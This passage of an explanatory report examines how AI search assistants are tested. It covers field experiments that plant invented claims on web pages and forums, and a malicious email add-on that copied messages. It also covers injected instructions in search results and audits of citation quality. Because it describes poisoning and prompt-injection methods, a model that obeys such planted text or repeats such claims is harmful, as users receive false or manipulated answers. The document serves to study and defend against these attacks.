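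The runs used the same prompts, so the firm should treat them as paired if it saved the individual results. Then only the prompts whose results changed matter. If the assistant is no different, a change from pass to fail is as likely as one from fail to pass, so the firm can calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one it observed, as it would for coin tosses. This is called McNemar's test. Each row below describes the same fall from 190 passes to 180.

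| Passed before, fail now | Failed before, pass now | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.099 |

The drop therefore exceeds ordinary sampling noise if no more than five prompts improved. Random variation in the model's answers does not invalidate the paired test, because it should cause changes in both directions equally often. But the result can be misleading if the firm chose its system prompt because it scored best last month. That score was probably partly luck, so some decline is likely even if the supplier changed nothing.

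A model can also change with little effect on its pass rate. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark and a quantised version scored 77.8%. The firm may not mind such a change if its users still get the right phone numbers.

If the pass rate falls, the firm must find out which component is responsible, since the search results may have changed along with the model. It can save the search results from the first run and give the model the same text again. If the pass rate recovers, the cause is probably the search service or the pages. The firm should also check its answer key, because if a manufacturer has changed its number, the test will mark the correct new number as a failure.

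## Field tests and incidents with planted web pages and malicious tools

Most laboratory experiments start with a bad page already in the search results, while field tests also cover how it gets there. A researcher or journalist publishes an invented claim on the public web, waits for search engines to find it, and questions live assistants as an ordinary user would. The claims have to be harmless, so these tests mostly concern subjects that few people ask about. People who plant pages for profit or politics don't have to keep their claims harmless, but outsiders rarely learn who paid them, what they published, or which users it reached.

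### One article on a personal website

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on a personal website that named Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Its evidence included a nonexistent South Dakota championship. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim to anyone who asked. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude did not.

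Germain had chosen an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed almost no searches for it, so Germain's article had little competition. The same trick might fail for a question such as which laptop to buy, because thousands of pages compete to answer it.

An earlier test involved a potentially more serious subject. In 2024, researchers posted fake studies of an invented disease that included a statement that the entire paper was made up. Within weeks, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, and some peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake studies. Unlike Germain's readers, anyone reading these studies could have discovered the falsehood without another source.

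### Ten assistants and an invented protocol

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on ten live assistants. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity), and six mainly serve the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The researchers first recorded which sites each assistant cited. On average, about eight of an assistant's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

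In April 2026, the researchers posted 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine such sites. Every article contained invented names and figures that they could recognise in an assistant's answers. They then questioned all ten assistants daily for a week. The percentages below cover only the assistants that cited an article on the topic, from the first day each did so.

| Planted topic | Assistants that cited it | Answers citing it | Answers repeating invented details |
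|---|---|---|---|
| A spacecraft-fuel protocol that does not exist | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| A keyboard that does not exist | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

All four English-web assistants cited the invented protocol. Only Perplexity among them cited the articles about programmers, and none cited the keyboard.

The percentages overstate how effective the planting was because they leave out the days before an assistant first cited an article. Across all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. A citation also doesn't show that the assistant accepted the article's claims, since an answer that mentioned an article only to question it would still have counted. After Perplexity began citing the protocol, it did so in 37% of its answers but never repeated the invented details.

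Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that the three topics other than the protocol mostly failed to catch on. That is fair, but Liu and colleagues also tried ten more inventions, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore, with three posts for each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one assistant's answers, and the most successful appeared in eight assistants' answers. The tenth, a scented storage box, apparently failed because the assistants misread its name. DeepSeek cited none of the ten.

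The question about programmers probably did badly because many genuine pages already discuss it. No genuine pages discussed the keyboard, but the researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice, which pages about real keyboards could also provide. They caution that the test cannot isolate the cause because the topics differed in several ways.

After 11 days, the researchers deleted all 27 articles. Citations fell but did not stop, and Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles when the test ended four days later. A delay like this would also affect honest corrections. If a printer company replaced an outdated number on its contact page, an assistant might keep giving the old one for days.

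### Where the page is published

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable content. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 by inventing claims, for example that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always painted red. They checked that ChatGPT could find little on each subject, then published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. In 31% of the 504 answers, the planted page influenced the answer or appeared among its sources.

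The result depended mostly on where the page was.

| Site hosting the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure of 31% therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice to put 20 pages on the established site, 21 on new sites they submitted and 15 on new sites they did not. The figure would have been higher if they had put every page on the established site, and zero if they had used only new sites and submitted none of them.

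Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with five pairs of articles about little-visited travel destinations. They posted one article in each pair on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers sooner. The best result for a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations in a week. Germain's single article did far better, perhaps because search engines had already indexed the journalist's site.

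Publishing more articles may help, but the evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues posted between one and 20 articles about each of several invented products on one popular site. Total citations rose from 24 for the product with one article to 128 for the product with 20. Because the products differed and a single answer could cite several articles, the test does not show that 20 articles made an assistant five times as likely to use any of them.

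Style seemed to matter less than in laboratory experiments. Guerra and colleagues found no clear effect from adding statistics, citations and a summary to a page, but only ten of their pages lacked these features, so they could have missed a modest effect.

The planted false claim appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. Tone had a clearer effect on whether answers included a warning. Among answers that used or cited a planted page, 41% expressed some doubt when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral.

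The wording of a question may matter more than its tone. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%. People who hear a claim in a chat group and then look it up in the same words may unknowingly do the same.

### Comments on pages that already rank well

An attacker can add a comment to a popular discussion instead of trying to get a new page noticed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* without posting anything online. They used three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. When an agent's search returned a chosen page, the researchers' software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract the agent received.

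The questions covered 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. For each topic, the researchers chose the page of user-written content that the agents retrieved most often. The agents retrieved these pages in 57% to 76% of runs. The reports named the invented product or business in 38% to 51% of those runs, which is 22% to 37% of all runs.

If the agent retrieved the altered page, it named a fictional roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but a fictional cryptocurrency investment in only 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the model was more suspicious of an unknown cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of one agent's reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

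404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, published in June 2026, presented the work by Zhang and colleagues as evidence about the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers never tried the attack on either company's products, because that would have meant posting false content on the live web. They did compare which sources the commercial research tools cited for the same questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% from OpenAI's Deep Research, so the two products' exposure to the attack may differ greatly. Assistants often read more pages than they cite, so the true exposure could be higher for both.

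The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete a promotional comment before a search engine indexed it. But a one-sentence restaurant recommendation is hard to moderate because genuine customers write the same thing.

### Paid placement

Liu and colleagues found 13 firms advertising generative engine optimisation as a service, eight for the Chinese market and five for the English-language one. Entry prices ran from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The firms offered to write content and track what assistants told users, and some offered to post on several sites at once. Their client numbers and success stories are advertising, so they show that a market exists but not that the services work.

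To see what a small budget would buy, the researchers paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented scientific imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, the AI assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that the researchers had made up. The test shows that someone can cheaply get false information into an assistant's answer. However, the researchers made only one purchase and checked only one assistant, and the posts had no genuine pages on the topic to compete with. A client in a crowded market might get much less for the money.

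A page's text rarely shows whether someone paid for it. Liu and colleagues list warning signs, such as an account that suddenly changes subject or near-identical posts on several sites, but they do not test how well these signs distinguish paid campaigns from ordinary marketing.

Moderators on Reddit report similar activity. One told 404 Media about a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice on cholesterol, then added a link to a health-tracking app once the thread had replies. The moderator believed that the app's creators were behind the thread and had used automated accounts for some of the comments. The same forum had already banned discussion of peptides, which are sold as supplements, because of fake promotion. Reddit said that it has long experience of detecting manipulation and that such tactics can backfire when users notice them.

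These accounts are evidence that people plant promotional content, but not that assistants repeated it. Showing that assistants repeated it would require a record of their answers from before and after the posts appeared, like the one from the $14 purchase, and moderators have no reason to keep such a record.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false stories from the network. One explanation was that the network had published enough pages to skew the material chatbots read.

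Alyukov and colleagues disputed this explanation later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of the study, chatbots referred to Kremlin-linked sites because of data voids, not because anyone had flooded the web. Both reports can be right, since NewsGuard measured whether chatbots repeat the claims, while Alyukov and colleagues asked why.

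The choice of questions strongly affects any such measurement. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network had spread. Reliable sites often don't cover such stories until a fact-checker does, so the questions are unusually likely to fall into data voids. They are a good test of how chatbots handle known propaganda, but the failure rate should not be applied to ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine, for which a search would return many established news sites.

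The field tests give the data-void explanation some support, because a single page was often enough to get an invented claim into an answer. They do not rule out an effect of volume, since citations also rose as Liu and colleagues published more articles. Search companies can block a network that relies on volume, but if the problem is a data void, another site can fill it until someone publishes a reliable page on the subject.

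### A tool that changed after adoption

Unlike a planted web page, a malicious tool can do harm without misleading the model. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on an add-on that let AI assistants send email through the service Postmark. The add-on worked normally for many versions until an update made it secretly copy every message to an outside address. Postmark, which had not made the add-on, warned its customers about it.

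Koi Security sells protection against harmful add-ons, so it benefits from publicity about them. However, Postmark's warning supports Koi's account. The case doesn't show how common such changes are.

The user would have noticed nothing wrong, because the assistant wrote the requested email, the recipient received it, and the confirmation was accurate. The tests of wrong tool results described earlier would not catch this, because the tool returned the right result while also doing something else. A careful review before adoption would not catch it either, because the early versions were harmless.

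A developer that runs a tool on its own computers can keep using a version it has checked and review each update before installing it. The developer can't do this when the tool runs on someone else's server, where the operator can change what the tool does without changing its name, description or the format of its results.

### How often it happens, and to which questions

One well-documented incident proves that an assistant can repeat a planted claim. Estimating how often this happens to users also requires knowing how many of their questions concern a subject with a planted page. Field tests cannot measure this, because researchers ask about the planted subject every time.

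If one question in 1,000 concerned such a subject, and planted claims appeared in 31% of the answers to those questions, as in Guerra and colleagues' test, about three in 10,000 of all answers would contain a planted claim. If one question in 100,000 concerned such a subject, the figure would be about three in a million. Companies keep their users' questions private, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

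A count of reported incidents can't supply the missing number either. Journalists report amusing or alarming failures, and victims may never discover that an answer was false. A rise in reports could come from more planting, more people using assistants, or more journalists looking for failures.

The evidence is better on which questions are most exposed. Imagine that an assistant reads five pages, and that a planted page is as likely to be among them as any genuine page on the subject. With m genuine pages, the chance that the assistant reads the planted one is:

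5 / (m + 1), or certainty if m is 4 or less

If an assistant reads up to five pages at random and one of the available pages is planted, its chance of reading that page depends on how many genuine pages there are. With 99 genuine pages, the chance is 5%, and the assistant also reads four pages that might contradict the planted one. With only four, it is certain to read the planted page, but it still reads four others that might contradict it. With none, the planted page is its only source. Real rankings are not random, so these figures are only a guide, but when good pages are scarce, a false one is more likely to be read and less likely to be contradicted.

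Guerra and colleagues included one subject with heavy news coverage, the Epstein case, and attached a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails to it. The claim appeared in only one of nine answers. This result fits the pattern, although a single page is weak evidence.

Recent events can also create a void suddenly. Of the five kinds of claim in the experiment, those about recent events succeeded most often, with odds about 3.6 times the average. Conspiracy theories succeeded least often, with odds about 0.3 times the average. The researchers suggest that assistants favour recent pages on news subjects and are more cautious with loaded questions, but they did not test either explanation.

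The printer assistant would be exposed on questions about discontinued models, newly announced recalls and small brands without a proper support site. A developer that tests only the most common questions would miss most of these. It could instead search for each product the assistant covers, count the independent pages that answer the question, and test most heavily where there are only one or two.

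## Audits of deployed assistants and their sources

Field tests with planted pages show that a false page can mislead an assistant, but they don't measure how well assistants answer the questions people usually ask. Auditors try to measure this by asking the assistants on the market many questions and grading the answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that the best systems answered more than 90% of questions about the day's news correctly, while Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* put the chance of a flawed answer about the US midterm elections at 90%. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a failure.

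### Three questions about one answer

An auditor can ask whether an answer is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether that page was a good choice of source. If the printer assistant gives a four-sentence answer with a link for each sentence, the auditor can ask these questions about each one.

| Sentence | Cited page | True? | Supported? | Sound source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts two years. | Manufacturer's guide to making a claim, which gives no length | Yes | No | Yes |
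| The printer takes type 40 cartridges. | Anonymous blog that lists type 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The support line closes at 5 p.m. | Manufacturer's contact page, which still shows last year's hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| The latest driver is version 6. | Forum thread about a different printer | No | No | No |

Each check, used alone, would pass two of the four sentences, and a different two each time. No sentence passes all three.

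The checks also need different evidence. To judge whether an answer is true, the auditor needs the correct answer from another source. To judge whether the cited page supports the answer, the auditor needs the page's text as it was when the assistant read it. To judge the choice of source, the auditor needs a view about which publishers suit which subjects, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

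### How often the answers are true

The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions, and used AI to grade the answers. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so chance does not explain the improvement.

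Oumi also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Google replied that the benchmark, which OpenAI built, contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Those objections are a good reason to distrust the hourly figure, but only Google has the search records needed for a better estimate.

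The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also points out that Oumi did not check whether ordinary search results would have served users better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about recent false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to both chatbots and search engines. NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. This is more encouraging than NewsGuard's 2025 report on the Pravda network, although 30 questions are too few to rank assistants reliably.

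Suzgun and colleagues tested models on same-day news, which a model cannot have learned in training. Over 14 days in February 2026, they turned BBC stories in six languages into 2,100 multiple-choice questions and put each one to six models with web search. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its lead of 0.6 points over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is better. The companies have since released newer models.

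In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 86.9% with five answer options to about 71% without them, which is closer to normal use. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in each of the other languages. The researchers attribute this mainly to poor retrieval of Hindi pages. However, BBC Hindi carries more of the local stories that models find hard in any language, and the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results.

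A false assumption in the question reduced accuracy far more. For example, the BBC had described the nine victims of an avalanche, but one altered question asked who the six survivors were and included the BBC's description of the victims as a wrong option. On questions like this, the accuracy of four models fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). The results reveal a weakness that an audit with only well-formed questions would miss, but they do not estimate everyday performance, because the researchers wrote the questions to mislead models and used only 100 per model, all in English.

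This audit counts an answer as correct if it is consistent with the BBC's report, so some of the recorded errors are disagreements between sources. For example, one Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. A model that repeated the English figure was marked wrong, even though the sources may have been counting different groups.

Other audits combine several faults in one score. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one with the BBC in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The EBU (2025) reported in its press release that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini accounts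 for much of the sourcing figure, because the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers and in under 25% for each of the others. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%.

Forum AI's 90% is also a combined figure. An election answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited an outlet controlled by a foreign state, so a factually accurate answer could fail. Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Separate scores are more useful to a developer. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes an audit designed to produce them, with 400 election prompts for each of six models. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, assessed accuracy, the handling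 of disputed claims, the choice of sources, and differences between English and Spanish answers.

The companies have said little about the EBU's findings. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* quotes only earlier statements, including one in which Google said it welcomes feedback to help it improve Gemini.

### Whether the cited page supports the answer

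Google's AI Overviews became more accurate and harder to check at the same time. Among the correct answers in Oumi's test, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell:

- October 2025: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%
- February 2026: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

States United's *AI and Elections*, a report on voting information, mistakenly calls the 37% and 56% figures "error rates", although both are based only on correct answers.

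In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined citations on a much larger scale. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and home repair. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations, each linking a passage of the answer to a web address.

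The researchers scored citations from 1 to 5 on three measures and counted a score of 1 or 2 as a failure:

- **Fidelity** is how well the page supports the passage. The failure rate was 30.6%.
- **Suitability** is whether that type of publisher is credible enough for the subject. The failure rate was 27.1%.
- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose fits the question, so an advertisement cited for a factual question would fail. The failure rate was 5.1%.

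None of these measures whether the answer is true.

GPT-4o mini did all the scoring. On 200 fidelity examples, it agreed closely with the majority view of three people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers chose those examples to include enough of the rarer faults, so agreement could differ on the real mix of citations.

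The comparison between companies is less reliable. Claude Haiku failed on fidelity in 12.3% of citations and GPT-5 in 42.3%, but the researchers had to extract the passages in different ways. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which may include claims unrelated to the link. For Claude, they list the "cited_text" field, which in Anthropic's search tool contains an extract from the web page. If they compared that extract with the page it came from, Claude would score high almost automatically. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in fidelity to differences between providers, but differences in extraction would also appear as differences between providers.

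To judge a citation, the auditor also has to retrieve the cited page. The researchers failed to do this for 36.8% of citations, or 41.7% of distinct addresses. Nearly half of the failed addresses blocked the researchers' software or did not load properly in it, and about a quarter were PDFs or Office files, so most were not dead links. After further filtering, 761,495 citations remained.

Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds, because forums and blogs were the hardest pages to retrieve. That is plausible for suitability, on which such pages often score badly. It does not follow for fidelity, since an assistant can report a forum post accurately. About 233,000 of the checked citations failed on fidelity, and 509,551 citations went unchecked. For all 1,271,046 citations, the possible range is therefore:

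- if every unchecked citation was sound: 233,000 / 1,271,046 ≈ 18%
- if every unchecked citation failed: 742,551 / 1,271,046 ≈ 58%

Neither extreme is likely, but the audit cannot narrow the range without assuming something about the missing pages.

Between 71% and 96% of answers, depending on the model, had at least one citation that failed on some measure. An assistant that gives more citations does worse on this count. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained such a failure. If every answer had 12.7 citations and the failures were independent, the figure would be 1 − 0.869^12.7, or about 83%. The observed 62.9% suggests that bad citations cluster in certain answers, although variation in the number of citations would also lower the figure.

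### Which sources assistants choose

Seo and colleagues' suitability score depends on the subject as well as the publisher. A forum page gets 5 for programming, where forums are a standard reference, and 1 for medicine. The score can reveal differences in sources between models that give the same answer. When the researchers asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. However, the score rates the type of publisher, not the individual page, so an official page with an outdated phone number would still get full marks.

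*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources assistants cite with those search engines show. The researchers put 55,936 queries, mostly derived from US trends in July and August 2025, to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the search engines listed an average of 10.3 on their first page. Of all the sites found, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both, and a quarter only in search engine results.

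The 37% figure makes the difference between AI and ordinary search look larger than it is, because a site cited once counts as much as one cited thousands of times. The comparison also covered only the first page of ordinary results, so a site on Google's second page could count as unique to AI. The comparison of quality is more useful to someone choosing between the two. Although the AI services selected fewer pages, their sources were no more credible, politically neutral or secure than those from ordinary search. In addition, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website, leaving users without a source to check.

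An assistant's sources also depend on which sites allow its developer automated access. In Suzgun and colleagues' audit, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC restricts automated access by AI companies, and the researchers suspect that assistants cite it less when their developers respect the restrictions. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other sites evidently carried most of the same facts. The alternatives were poorer for Hindi questions, for which the most-cited site was the English Wikipedia.

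Some subjects have an obvious best source. States United found that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. An answer about a registration deadline can be correct without a link to an authoritative source, but a voter with the link can find out if the deadline changes.

### Tracing an error to a component

Suzgun and colleagues also tried to establish where errors begin by having three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers into categories. These judges attributed 71.5% of the errors to retrieval: 38.8% to a failure to retrieve relevant content and 32.7% to a source that covered the topic but gave different details. The tested model had found the right source and misread it in only 3.3% of cases. All three judges agreed on just over half of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that these categories do not separate the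 search engine from the tested model, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

An auditor can get stronger evidence by changing one component at a time.

| Step | What it tests | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with plain search results | Whether a better page was available | Anyone, but the assistant may have sent different queries |
| Switch search off | Whether the error comes from the model's memory | The developer, or anyone if the product has the setting |
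| Replay the question with the saved pages | Whether those pages and that model reproduce the error | The developer, or roughly anyone who can rent the model |
| Swap the model and keep the pages | Whether the error depends on the model | The developer, or roughly anyone who can rent both models |

Auditors need to run each step many times, because a single changed answer proves nothing. Google's AI Overviews can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart.

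Suzgun and colleagues turned off search for all their US and Canadian questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, but the models still answered 51% to 61% correctly. Some of those answers were correct by chance, since each question had five options. If a model that scored 57% picked at random whenever it could not otherwise answer, it got about 46% of the questions right without guessing ((0.57 − 0.20) / 0.80).

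In Oumi's test, Google wrongly answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day. Google's answer linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who checks those pages might suspect Wikipedia, but the model may have learned the wrong year in training or taken it from a page that it did not cite.

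Nobody has published the remaining steps for this case, so the table uses invented counts to show how an auditor would interpret real ones. Each row represents 20 runs.

| Set-up | Answers giving 1987 |
|---|---|
| Assistant as deployed | 15 |
| Search off | 4 |
| Saved pages, same model | 16 |
| Saved pages without Wikipedia's "1987", same model | 2 |
| Original saved pages, different model | 3 |

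Given the saved pages, the model makes the error about as often as the live assistant does, so the auditor has probably captured the material that matters. The model seldom gives 1987 from memory. Deleting one year from one page nearly eliminates the error, so Wikipedia's text is a cause. A different model usually avoids the error when given the same text, perhaps by mentioning both years, so the first model's handling of the conflict is also a cause. The auditor would then look for the *Gleaner* report in the plain search results. If it is there, the assistant's own queries or its selection of pages left out a better source.

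With these counts, either correcting the page or replacing the model would have prevented most of the wrong answers, so no single component caused the error. Percentages such as 71.5% for retrieval don't show when an error has more than one cause, because each error is counted in only one category.

Only Google could carry out the full procedure on AI Overviews. An outsider could run a Gemini model through Google's developer service, but it might differ from the version in Search. A firm that rents its components can usually switch search off and try another model. Replaying the question is harder if the search supplier encrypts the page text, as Anthropic does. The firm also has to check that the hosted model has not changed between runs.

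Explaining even an error that seems simple may require the developer's records. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of it, but linked to the organisation's own site, which listed Ma among 165 members. The model may have overlooked the name, or the system may have given it only part of the list. Seo and colleagues could not separate retrieval faults from writing faults in their audit either, and they note that closed commercial search systems currently prevent the experiments needed to separate them.

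### Whether testing final answers is enough

Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should study such interactions directly. Testing a model alone misses the effects of the prompts, filters and search results around it, while testing only the finished product can expose a harmful result without showing what caused it or who could fix it. They want auditors to follow data from one component to the next, vary the configuration, and check whether safety measures still work once other companies' components are involved. They expect this to become harder as agents choose their own tools, because each request may then use a different chain of components.

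The opposing view is that an auditor needs to test only the final answer, because that is all a user receives. The answer reflects every interaction, including those nobody thought to look for. Outsiders can collect answers without anyone's permission, and a regulator could set a maximum error rate and let developers work out how to meet it. Suzgun and colleagues found the Hindi gap and the weakness on false assumptions without seeing inside any of the products.

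This view is convincing for deciding whether an assistant is good enough to use, provided the test questions resemble real ones, but less convincing for deciding what to repair. A developer cannot tell from scores for Hindi answers whether to pay for a better index, improve the queries or change the model. A test of final answers also finds only the failures that its questions trigger. The case of the French printer owner who reaches a German helpline will appear in the results only if somebody tests through a VPN, which an auditor is more likely to think of after learning how the assistant infers location.

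Neumann and Singh report no experiment in which an audit of interactions found a fault that tests of final answers had missed. Checking every interaction is also impractical, since even ten components with three settings each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that openness has risks too, because publishing a system's safety prompts could help attackers.

They propose adding these audits to existing ones, and their argument is strongest on this point. Auditors can test final answers widely and then trace the common or serious failures. Tracing requires the developer to save the queries, page text, model version and settings behind each tested answer.

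### Access for outside auditors

Outside auditors cannot get those records by asking an assistant questions. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and information integrity, and hope to repeat their study regularly.

The European Union's Digital Services Act may help auditors, because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format", and that definition could plausibly cover the AI answers in Google Search. A stand-alone assistant is harder to classify because it answers some questions without searching. Researchers can already collect answers and links themselves, so the most useful data to request would be the rewritten queries and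 the text that reached the model.

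## Tests of methods that limit the influence of outside components

A developer can use an audit to find which answers went wrong, but can't rewrite the web page or repair the tool that caused them. The developer can only limit how much those components affect the system. The main approaches restrict different things and have different drawbacks.

| Approach | What it restricts | Typical cost in useful work |
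|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Which instructions it follows | It refuses some harmless requests |
| Designing the system | Which actions outside text can cause | It can't finish some ordinary tasks |
| Combining sources | How far one page can change the answer | It answers more slowly and may miss facts spread over several pages |
| Checking suppliers | Which pages, tools and versions it uses | It loses good sources that nobody has approved |

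### Training models to rank instructions

Under published behaviour rules, web pages have no authority to give instructions, but a model has to learn to apply such a rule. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) presented an early training method for this, developed at OpenAI. They argued that models obeyed injected instructions because the models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's system prompt. Their hierarchy put the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages.

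The training examples covered instructions a model should follow as well as ones it should ignore. To teach the model to follow harmless instructions, the researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to write the poem that the whole request would have produced. To teach it to ignore harmful instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without them. For web search, another model learned by trial and error to add misleading instructions to search results, and the main model learned to answer as if the results were unaltered.

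Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a copy trained without these examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of training. Only describing the hierarchy in the system prompt was much less effective. But the trained model refused more of the harmless requests that resembled attacks.

The 2024 method trained the model to ignore every instruction on a web page. OpenAI's later rules let some tool results carry implicit authority, which is more useful to programmers but harder to teach a model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and penalises the most serious violations more heavily.

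System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show rapid progress since then. According to VentureBeat's account of the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on a browser agent without added safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. Much of its protection therefore came from the safeguards around the model, so a firm that rents a model should find out whether it gets those too.

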